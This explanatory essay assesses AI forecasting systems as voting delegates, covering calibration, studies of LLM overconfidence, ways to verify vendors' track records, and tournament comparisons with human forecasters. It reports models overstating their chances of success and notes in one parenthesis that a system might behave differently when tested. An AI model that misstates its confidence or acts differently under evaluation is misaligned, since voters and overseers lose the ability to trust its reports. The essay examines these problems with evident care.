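The uncertainty term makes it risky to compare scores from different tests. If only 5% of the events in a test happen, someone who says 5% every time scores 0.0475, which looks far better than B's 0.16 but requires no insight. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point about hit rates, which mean little without knowing how hard the questions were, since anyone can correctly predict that the sun will rise. A principal should therefore compare systems on the same questions and check how much better each one scores than a forecaster who always gives the base rate.

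### Acting on a calibrated forecast

Calibration matters to a voter because it justifies taking a forecast at face value. Suppose a calibrated system puts the risk of job losses at 25% for each of 100 measures like the minimum-wage increase. Job losses then follow in 25 cases, and low-paid workers gain in the other 75. The first voter, who scores these outcomes at −5 and +3, gets 75 × 3 − 25 × 5 = 100 points by voting yes every time, or +1.0 per vote, as the forecast implied. Voting no every time would bring 0.

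Someone who has only the forecast can't do better. The forecast is the same for all 100 measures, so it gives no reason to treat any of them differently, and voting yes on a random selection would only lose points. The same reasoning applies at 10%, 60% and every other value, so over many votes, no other rule based on the forecast alone beats voting as if the forecast were true.

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, call this property "no regret". They pair it with "accurate loss estimation", which means that decision-makers know in advance how well their decisions will turn out on average. The second property is especially valuable in policy, where the results may arrive years later or never. Zhao and colleagues caution that both properties hold on average and guarantee nothing about any single decision. A voter can also improve on the forecast if they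 know something it leaves out, for example that the city's largest employer is about to move away.

The argument depends on calibration. If the system's "25%" events happen 40% of the time, the first voter's 100 yes votes bring 60 × 3 − 40 × 5 = −20 points. The expected score falls from +1.0 to −0.2 per vote, so the delegate should have voted no.

The same error does not harm the second voter, because her vote flips at 23.1% and her delegate votes no at both 25% and 40%. A calibration error changes a vote only when the voter's flipping point lies between the stated probability and the true one.

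An overconfident system does the most harm to voters who have a lot to lose from an outcome whose risk it understates. Suppose forecaster C gives a 5% risk of job losses to measures where the true risk is 20%. The first voter's delegate is still right to vote yes, although these votes bring an average of +1.4 instead of the +2.6 that C's forecasts imply. A third voter lives from payslip to payslip and scores the job losses at −27, so her delegate should vote no when the risk is above 10%. With C's forecasts, it votes yes and she loses an average of 3 points each time. She would have been better off with A, whose 50% forecasts lead to a no vote on everything.

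A system that serves thousands of people with different values needs to be calibrated across the whole range of probabilities, since almost any probability will be close to the point at which somebody's vote would change.

Zhao and colleagues base a standard, "decision calibration", on the idea that errors matter only if they could change a decision. It is meant for forecasts with many possible outcomes, such as the effects of a minimum-wage increase on jobs, prices, working hours and business closures. The data needed to check full calibration grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes, but someone choosing between a few actions needs far less. Zhao and colleagues used the standard to correct image-recognition models, tested on photographs of skin lesions and other images, and decisions based on the models improved. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024)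 objects that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for a choice between two actions. This is a serious problem for a system with thousands of categories, but probably less serious for a ballot measure with a handful of outcomes.

### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A had to know that half the events would happen, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who controls the events, such as whether it rains. If the forecaster's method involves no randomness, the opponent can ruin its calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.

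The forecaster can avoid this problem by picking at random between, say, 49% and 51%, so that the opponent can no longer tell whether the forecast will be above or below 50%. Foster and Vohra showed that a suitable random method can bring the stated probabilities as close as one likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of events. The method needs only a record of past forecasts and outcomes, not an understanding of the weather or the economy.

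A good reliability diagram from a vendor is weak evidence of expertise. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested by their Brier score and not by calibration alone. No trick guarantees a good Brier score. If the events are fair coin tosses, nobody can average better than 0.25 in the long run, and when events do follow a pattern, a forecaster has to find it to score well.

A good average can also hide errors on one subject. Suppose a system gives 25% to 200 events, half of them about elections and half about employment. Ten of the election events happen and 40 of the employment events do. The total is 50 out of 200, or 25%, so the diagram looks perfect. But the minimum-wage voter relies on the employment forecasts, which are off by the same 15 points that turned the vote from +1.0 to −0.2. The principal can detect this only by scoring employment questions separately, which leaves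 fewer forecasts in each bin.

### How well calibrated LLMs are

Most recent calibration tests have an LLM answer a question and state the probability that its answer is correct. In the terms of Zhao and colleagues, this kind of calibration supports one sort of decision, whether to accept the model's answer or leave the question open. That isn't quite what a voter needs, but the tests do show whether the model's stated probabilities track how often it is right.

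Models are overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions after registering their analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

The average combines errors in both directions. The models were overconfident on logic problems from the law school admission test, where they got only 58.6% right, and underconfident on easy science questions. To vary the difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the true probability. For guesses within one year, the models' stated probabilities averaged 34.2%, while the true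 average was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, while the true average was 92.0%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by much too little, a pattern psychologists have long found in people. If the pattern extends to policy, a delegate's probabilities will be least reliable on the hardest questions, which are presumably the ones voters most want help with.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones can do considerably better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that only an eyewitness could answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini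 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367, worse than Google's previous generation of models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, while Opus 4.6 had a very slightly better Brier score. Opus 4.6's stated confidence was below its accuracy on all four types of question. Underconfidence would be safer than overconfidence in many settings, but a delegate's understated confidence can also fall on the wrong side of a voter's flipping point.

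ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also reflects how often the model is right. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25%. That doesn't necessarily make them badly calibrated. A model that is right 60% of the time and always says 60% is perfectly calibrated, yet it scores 0.24. Flash-Lite's result is clearer. The uncertainty term in Murphy's formula can never exceed 0.25, so at least 0.117 of its score must be calibration error.

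The starkest miscalibration comes from a test on unsolved problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then spent about three weeks trying to solve them. After the researchers removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, 87 remained. The model had given these an average chance of 61.7%, and it solved nine, or 10.3%.

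| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, so the model would have done better by answering 50% every time. Someone who knew the overall success rate in advance and answered 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. But the model resembles forecaster C more than forecaster A, since its forecasts partly distinguished solved problems from unsolved ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, it had given the solved one a higher probability about 71% of the time (counting ties as half).

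The design probably makes the model look worse than an ordinary set of questions would. The model chose the problems itself, so it was likely to include any whose difficulty it badly underestimated, while it left out those whose difficulty it overestimated. There were also only nine successes, and several shared a method of proof. Even so, a gap of 51 points is far too large to be due to chance, and a delegate that picks its own questions could be overconfident for the same reason.

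### What training does to calibration

Part of the overconfidence may come from how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. If raters prefer a confident tone, the model may learn to sound surer than it should. Michael and colleagues raise this as a possible cause but didn't test it. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work that found RLHF distorts a model's internal probabilities.

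The evidence on reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem before answering, is mixed. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, against 0.150 for the six ordinary chat models. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probabilities (0.94 against 0.48). More than nine times out of ten, the chat models gave a confidence that was a multiple of 5%. But the chat group included some small and older models, so reasoning training can't explain the whole difference.

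ConfidenceBench has a cleaner comparison, because it ran the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high. Some of that gain may come from better accuracy rather than better calibration. Another study that ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite found that fine-tuning models for reasoning can make them worse at declining questions that have no answer. A delegate could face many such questions, since some policy effects can't be predicted from the available evidence.

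A model's internal activity may also contain better information about whether its answers are correct than its stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal inside several models that tracked quite accurately whether an answer was correct. The models' stated confidence hardly depended on this signal, and the two lay in nearly perpendicular directions within the models' internal activity. When the researchers adjusted the models so that their stated confidence matched the signal, calibration improved by a factor of four to seven.

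A voter who uses a commercial chatbot can't make that adjustment, since it requires access to the model's internals. The voter can still correct the forecasts from outside, reading "25%" as 40% if events given that probability have happened 40% of the time. This requires a record of the system's forecasts on the relevant subject, and the correction may stop working when the company replaces the model. Flash-Lite did poorly compared with its predecessors, which suggests that a voter shouldn't count on a new version being better calibrated than the old one.

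## Verifying the track record

To correct a system's forecasts or compare it with a rival, the principal needs its track record, meaning a dated set of forecasts by an identified system, scored after the outcomes are known. The company that sells the system usually supplies this record, which can make the system look better than it is in several ways, some of them accidental. Six checks catch most of these problems.

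| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| An outsider recorded each forecast before the outcome | Forecasts written or edited afterwards |
| The record includes every forecast | Hidden misses |
| Someone else set the questions and scored them | Easy questions and generous scoring |
| The system had no access to the answers | Credit for looking up what happened |
| Other forecasters answered the same questions | Good scores that only reflect easy questions |
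| The model, prompts and tools are the ones now on offer | Credit earned by a different system |

Tournaments about future events pass most of these checks by design. Metaculus, a website where people and AI systems forecast the news, runs a continuous test called FutureEval. Its model leaderboard uses one standard prompt for every model, and the answers can't leak because nobody knows them yet (Metaculus, 2026). Metaculus also ranks bots by total score rather than average, which discourages answering only selected questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, a bot called futuresearch had a top-five average but finished 41st because it answered only 51 of 297 questions. Metaculus notes that the bot may just have been lucky on those.

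### FiveThirtyNine

Testing a system on past events takes hours rather than the months needed for a live tournament, but it is much harder to keep the system from seeing the answers. In September 2024, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, weigh reasons for and against, and estimate a probability. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported that the bot got 87.7% of 177 past Metaculus questions right, compared with 87.0% for the site's crowd of forecasters. They concluded that the bot was superhuman because they considered crowds mostly superhuman.

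The test had two safeguards meant to keep it fair. GPT-4o's training data supposedly ended in October 2023, before the events in question, and the bot could read only articles published before a set date.

Critics quickly found problems with both. One question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A critic searched Google for pages on the subject from before October 2023, and the top result was an August 2022 article updated in April 2024. The bot's code did check for update dates, but the dates listed on web pages aren't always correct. Search rankings can leak answers too, since articles that turned out to be right may attract more readers and move up the results. GPT-4o also had information about Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House in late October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question.

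The researcher Danny Halawi then ran the bot's code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. Its Brier score was 0.195, against 0.141 for the crowd (lower is better). Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the bot was about halfway between that strategy and the crowd. This is hard to reconcile with a claim of superhuman forecasting, though it doesn't show how much of the original result came from leaks.

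The original result was also weak evidence in itself. A lead of 0.7 percentage points on 177 questions is about one question. Phan and colleagues gave a margin of ±1.4 points, but if "accuracy" means the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, the choice of questions alone creates a margin of almost ±5 points. Their figure may measure something narrower, such as variation in the bot's answers between runs.

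Tests on past events are still useful for building a system. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, start-ups give their bots snapshots of old data and rerun the same questions after each change to see whether it helped. But a company that has tuned its bot on a set of questions shouldn't count those questions in its track record.

### Proving when a forecast was made

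The simplest way to prove when a forecast was made is to have someone else keep a copy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) records forecasts from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, three companies that sell AI forecasts. It shows their probabilities and reasoning beside those of experts and the Metaculus community, and gives the date Metaculus settled each question.

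A company that wants to keep a forecast private until the outcome is known can publish a cryptographic commitment. It writes down the forecast, adds a long random number, and runs the text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a short string of characters. In practice, nobody can work back from the string to the text or find a different text that produces the same string. Without the random number, a rival could hash every forecast from 0% to 100% and see which one matches. The company publishes the string before the event and the text afterwards, and anyone can rerun the function to check that the two match.

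Hashing and timestamping cost practically nothing. A laptop computes a hash in a tiny fraction of a second, and free timestamping services combine many hashes into a single blockchain entry.

A commitment doesn't show how many other forecasts the company made. The company could commit to both 10% and 90% on the same question and later reveal only the forecast that scored better. The principal therefore needs a list of questions drawn up by someone other than the company, with exactly one commitment for each. Any forecast the company fails to reveal should get the worst possible score.

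### Proving which system made it

Proving which model produced a forecast is harder. The company that runs the model can sign a log of its answers, which takes little computation, but anyone relying on the log has to trust the company.

Some chips offer stronger evidence, called attestation. A protected part of the chip measures the software and model it has loaded, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. The principal compares this measurement with that of the version that earned the track record, but still has to trust the chip maker. In 2024 benchmarks on Nvidia's H100 chips, running in this protected mode slowed most LLM queries by less than 7%.

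A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by showing mathematically that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing the model's internals. It takes much more computation, though. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof for one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Newer methods are probably faster, but a forecasting system may query its model many times for one forecast. When Scott Alexander tried FutureSearch for Astral Codex Ten, it cited 212 sources for a single forecast.

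Attestation also depends on digital signatures, which may need replacing soon. In December 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #197* that US security agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers, though he considered the situation still unclear. Hash commitments should be safer, because known quantum attacks weaken hash functions much less than they weaken common signature methods.

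A voter with an ordinary chatbot can't use attestation or zero-knowledge proofs unless the provider offers them. The voter can ask the same set of questions again from time to time and look for sudden changes in the answers, although this only detects a change and doesn't identify the new version. (No proof of identity rules out a system that behaves differently when tested.)

### Records that go out of date

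A system's performance also depends heavily on its scaffolding, meaning the prompts, search tools and program steps around the model. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus' *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*, based on 39 developers, concludes that scaffolding choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading model. A record that FutureSearch earned with a particular model therefore gives a voter little evidence about how the same model performs in a plain chat window.

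The model's version matters as well. In the spring tournament, Metaculus ran 65 of its own bots with essentially the same prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 11.3 and the later GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, both at high reasoning effort. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-5.2 may not be worse.

Companies release new versions faster than anyone can test them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) records the release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 19 November 2026. Metaculus published its summer tournament results twelve days later, and they can't include that model. A principal who wants a long track record has to keep using an older model, because current ones have a short record or none. Keeping the older model seems wiser for a vote, as long as the provider still offers it.

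### How many forecasts are enough

A record can pass all six checks and still be too short. Suppose a company shows 50 forecasts of 80%. If the system is perfectly calibrated, about 40 of the events should happen, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error of the observed share is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057,

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% margin of about 11 percentage points. A calibrated system could easily see anything from 69% to 91% of these events happen. Fifty forecasts can reveal gross overconfidence but not much else.

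How precise the record must be depends on the voter. In the minimum-wage example, the first voter's delegate makes a serious mistake if events it puts at 25% really happen 40% of the time. About 70 forecasts of 25% would give an 80% chance of detecting an error that large. The second voter's decision flips at 23.1%, so she needs to know the true frequency to within two points. That takes about 1,800 forecasts of 25%, and no AI system is likely to have that many on employment policy.

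Comparing two systems is easier if both answer the same questions. The principal subtracts one Brier score from the other on each question and averages the differences. The number of questions required is

*n* = (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²,

where *d* is the true gap between the systems and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, which measures how much they vary from question to question. The 2.8 combines two standard choices: a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and an 80% chance of finding a real one.

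| True gap in Brier score | Questions needed if *s* = 0.1 | Questions needed if *s* = 0.065 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 49 | 21 |
| 0.02 | 196 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 784 | 331 |

With a standard deviation of 0.1, 50 questions are enough to detect only gaps of about 0.04 or more. That is a big gap, since the calibrated forecaster B and the overconfident forecaster C from the previous section are only 0.0225 apart. Their differences have a standard deviation of 0.12, so it would take about 220 questions to show that C is worse.

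The table's lower figure, 0.065, comes from real data. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, with market prices on 57 questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173, with a 95% interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065. But the superforecasters saw an earlier market price before answering, which probably kept their forecasts close to it. Two systems that work independently would differ more, so 0.1 is a reasonable planning figure.

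All this assumes that the questions are independent, which races in the same election are not. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. It was published by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions. Even with the lower standard deviation, the gap would have to be about 0.046, three times as large, for 16 independent questions to reveal it reliably. The superforecasters also gave Democrats better chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan. Democrats won all four, so a single national swing could account for most of the lead.

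Alexander's FutureSearch forecast took five minutes and cost $8, so 784 of them would cost about $6,300. It is harder to find that many separate questions that will have answers soon than to pay for the forecasts.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus has the best direct comparison between AI systems and expert humans. It gives bots and a team of ten professional forecasters the same questions about future events, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, and hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It picks the ten bots that did best on other questions and combines their answers, usually by taking the median. In the table, a score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

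| Tournament | Bot team's score | Professionals clearly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The latest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The bots have clearly improved since 2025. The 95% interval for their spring 2026 score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, entirely above the Q2 2025 interval, which ended at −11.41.

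The summer score is too imprecise to establish a tie between the professionals and the bots. The *p*-value Wilson gives, 0.935, implies a margin of roughly six points either way, so either group could be well ahead. The spring comparison used 99 questions, but an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points would require about 1,650.

A principal will probably also use one bot rather than a combination of ten. In the spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the team of professionals. Nine of the ten professionals outranked every bot that season, and four did in the summer. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

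Ordinary chatbots lag behind specialised systems. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimated the lag at about six months and predicted that chatbots would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. In February, Metaculus had projected that models with its standard prompt would overtake professional forecasters by mid-2027.

### The first AI winner of the Metaculus Cup

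On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Cup is a seasonal competition in which humans and bots forecast about fifty questions. Other AI systems came second and fifth. A year earlier, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus bot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished 37th of 551. Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning this time.

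Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told Hindustan Times that it took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them, which suggests that a vendor's funding is a poor guide to its accuracy.

The human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and luck could play a large part over only fifty questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens such tournament results to exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

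### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses far more questions but has a weaker human comparison. Half its questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), and projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026.

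AI systems may have reached parity with superforecasters earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (*p* = 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were too, with *p*-values around 0.15. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, and the Institute itself describes parity as "likely".

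Its superforecasters last made predictions in July 2024, so comparing them with newer AI systems, which answer different questions, relies on statistical adjustments. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has an obvious commercial interest, but the Institute concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. It has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

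Dominus found a more basic problem with the market questions. Forecasters see the market's price as it stood ten days before their answers are due, so a system can do well by repeating it. On ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and higher is better, repeating that price would score 70.9. The benchmark's own baseline models, which lack the tools of specialised systems, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6, so both seem to have improved on the price.

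There may be no market price to start from for a vote on a local measure, so a principal should ask how a system scores without one.

Scores from different dates aren't comparable either. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) correctly reported the superforecasters' score on market questions as 80.3 in April. By August, their score had fallen to 75.6, even though they had made no new forecasts, because the scale had shifted as new questions came in.

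### Luck among many entrants

The winner of a large competition usually looks better than it is, because winning takes some luck as well as skill. In the spring tournament, Metaculus scored bots against one another, so an average bot got about zero. The top bot averaged 18.9, with a standard error of about 1.9. If all 173 bots had been equally good, with random errors of that size, the best would still have averaged about 5. Luck therefore can't explain most of the winner's lead over the field. It could easily explain the order near the top, since Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* puts the top ten between 13.2 and 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide.

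Astral Codex Ten checked the standings partway through the summer Metaculus Cup and found that only two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th.

Dominus tested 527 of ForecastBench's entrants against the market price, and 442 were significantly worse. Two, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, were significantly better before correcting for the number of tests. Chance alone would produce about two such results, and neither was significant after the correction. Dominus still takes both seriously because other people had singled them out beforehand.

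Selection can also happen in private. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions of its system on 50 questions each and publishes only the best result. With the standard deviation of 0.1 used above, the published version's Brier score will look about 0.026 better on average than it really is, or somewhat less if the versions make similar forecasts. This bias is larger than the gap between forecasters B and C. To avoid it, evaluators can choose a system on one set of questions and judge it on another, as Metaculus does with its team of ten bots.

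### Trading profits

Some founders cite trading profits instead of scores. One told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* names him as Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, and gives the sum as $1.9 million. Hindustan Times puts it at $1.94 million and calls it the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. FutureSearch claims to have beaten the stock market by 25%, and its $100,000 Kalshi portfolio grew by 6% between June and September.

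Alexander believes these claims, and betting has advantages as a test. Bets are dated, the market settles them, and a bad forecast costs money. But the total profit doesn't show how many bets produced it. Sixteen successful double-or-nothing bets in a row would turn $35 into $2.3 million. One gambler has a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing that by luck, but if a million people tried, about 15 would succeed, and we would be more likely to hear about them than about the rest. Luck is a much less plausible explanation if the profit came from thousands of separate bets, which an AI system could place.

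Profits reported by a few successful firms don't show how well AI traders do in general, because winners are unrepresentative. The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors* reports that 819 accounts took 91% of the winnings on congressional races, while the other 99% of accounts together lost $15 million. Skill probably played a part, since many of the winning accounts were automated or belonged to professionals.

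Even a genuine trading profit doesn't measure what a voter needs from a delegate. A trader can skip hard questions and bet only where the price looks wrong, whereas a delegate has to deal with whatever is on the ballot. Speed also helps a trader, but it hardly matters for a vote scheduled months ahead. Profits may also be hard to repeat. The founder with the $2 million told Alexander he couldn't do it again, because his AI had already made the easiest profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. To use trading results as evidence, a principal would need a record of every bet from every account the firm has run, including accounts it closed at a loss.

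## Judging whether the record carries over to policy questions

Most questions in these track records get clear answers within a few months. A vote on a higher minimum wage depends on how the increase would affect jobs over several years, compared with leaving the wage alone. Only one of the two outcomes occurs, so nobody can observe the difference. A delegate with an excellent tournament record may therefore be untested on the kind of question it votes on.

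### When a question is out of range

When FutureSearch gave Scott Alexander's US-China treaty on AI a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%, he argued that AI forecasters have proved themselves on questions like who will win the next election, but that there is less evidence about how they handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events. He added that AI experts have previously beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

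Both points are reasonable. No forecaster has a record on treaties that rely on cryptographic checks of data centres, and disagreement from a group with a better record on the same subject is a good reason to doubt a forecast. But Alexander made the argument only after seeing the forecasts. In the same essay, he had asked both systems whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, which is also far from anything a tournament tests. They gave 7% and 8.8%, a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, and he took the agreement as a good sign.

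The reply is an excuse if he would have accepted a forecast of 30% from the same systems. A principal can guard against such excuses by writing down which questions are out of range before asking any. If the systems can't judge the treaty, its chances are very uncertain, and rejecting the forecast doesn't make them as good as its supporters had hoped.

Part of a strange question may also be ordinary. A treaty would presumably require formal negotiations first, and forecasters get tested on questions like whether two governments will open negotiations within a year. If a system with a good record on diplomacy gives negotiations a low chance, the treaty can't be more likely than that over the same period.

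Accuracy on a near question doesn't always help with a distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomised trial on whether LLMs improve people's laboratory skills. The Institute also asked the forecasters how likely a human-caused disease outbreak was to kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. People who had predicted the trial well gave much the same answers as people who had predicted it badly, so their accuracy on the trial was little help in choosing between their views.

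Whether Alexander's movement was wasting its money depended on how much the campaign changed the treaty's chances, and he couldn't have learned that from even a correct forecast of 1%. The campaign might have raised the chances tenfold, from 0.1%, or they might have been 1% without it.

### Conditional and causal forecasts

Policy votes also require distinguishing conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome in the cases where a policy is adopted, whatever else those cases have in common. A causal forecast is the probability if the policy were adopted and everything else stayed the same. An outcome can be more likely in the cases where a policy is adopted even though the policy itself makes it less likely.

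Suppose a recession has a 50% chance, and a stimulus bill passes in 80% of recessions but only 20% of booms. The bill cuts the risk of heavy job losses from 50% to 40% in a recession and from 15% to 10% in a boom, so it helps either way. In 1,000 such cases, the average results would be:

| | Cases | Risk of heavy job losses | Cases with heavy job losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recession, bill passes | 400 | 40% | 160 |
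| Recession, bill fails | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Boom, bill passes | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Boom, bill fails | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The bill passes in 500 cases, and heavy job losses follow in 170 of them (34%). It fails in the other 500, and heavy losses follow in 110 (22%). A voter who compares these conditional forecasts will think the bill adds 12 percentage points to the risk.

For the causal forecasts, the chance of recession has to stay at 50% whether or not the bill passes. The risk is then 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% with the bill and 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 15% = 32.5% without it. The bill cuts the risk by 7.5 points, and it looks harmful only because legislators mostly pass it when the economy is already in trouble.

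Checking calibration won't reveal the problem. Heavy job losses do follow 34% of the time when the bill passes, so the reliability diagram is perfect, and a longer track record would only confirm the calibration. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes the general point in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional probability of 90% describes what to expect after observing that something was done, which can differ from what would happen if one did it.

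This is a problem for Robin Hanson's futarchy, which bases decisions on conditional bets. Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which kind coin B is. The coin with the higher price is then flipped, contracts on it pay $1 for heads, and traders in the other coin get their money back.

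Coin A starts with a slightly better chance of heads, but traders bid the price of B far above the price of A. If B turns out to be the tails version, nobody will flip it and its buyers get a refund, so a contract on B only counts when B is certain to land heads. That makes the contract worth close to $1, even though B had only a 59% chance of heads.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices like these mislead. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set the price but before someone makes the decision. He proposes announcing the time of the decision just before making it and letting people with inside information trade. If the date is uncertain, a separate market just before each possible date can include waiting as one of the options.

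An AI delegate can follow similar advice by forecasting as late as possible, with the latest economic data, but the data have to be very good. Suppose the data make a recession 95% likely. The conditional forecasts for the stimulus bill become 39.6% if it passes and 43.9% if it fails. The bill now looks helpful, but the gap of 4.3 points is less than half its true effect of 9.75 points. The forecasts understate the effect because the recession is still uncertain, and the bill's failure is itself a sign that it may not have come.

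A principal can also ask an AI system for the causal forecast directly. Alexander recommends this because an AI forecaster, unlike a trader, has no money at stake in how the question is worded. After he sent FutureSearch a draft of his essay, the company added explicitly causal forecasts. The answer still can't be scored like an ordinary forecast, so the principal should also ask for the estimates behind it, several of which can be compared with past data. For the stimulus bill, these are the chance of recession, how often such bills pass in good and bad times, and the four risks in the table.

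### Scoring the policy nobody chose

A forecaster who understands causation may still have a reason to misreport their estimates. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager choosing between two developers. The estimated chance of finishing a project on time is 60% for developer A in one market and 80% for developer B in another. The manager pays experts for improving these estimates, but can check only the estimate for the developer they hire.

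An expert believes the right estimates are 70% for developer A and 80% for developer B. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because B's estimate was already right. If she pushes B's estimate below 70% by pretending B is incompetent, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's estimate. The manager gets the worse developer, and B's false estimate never gets tested.

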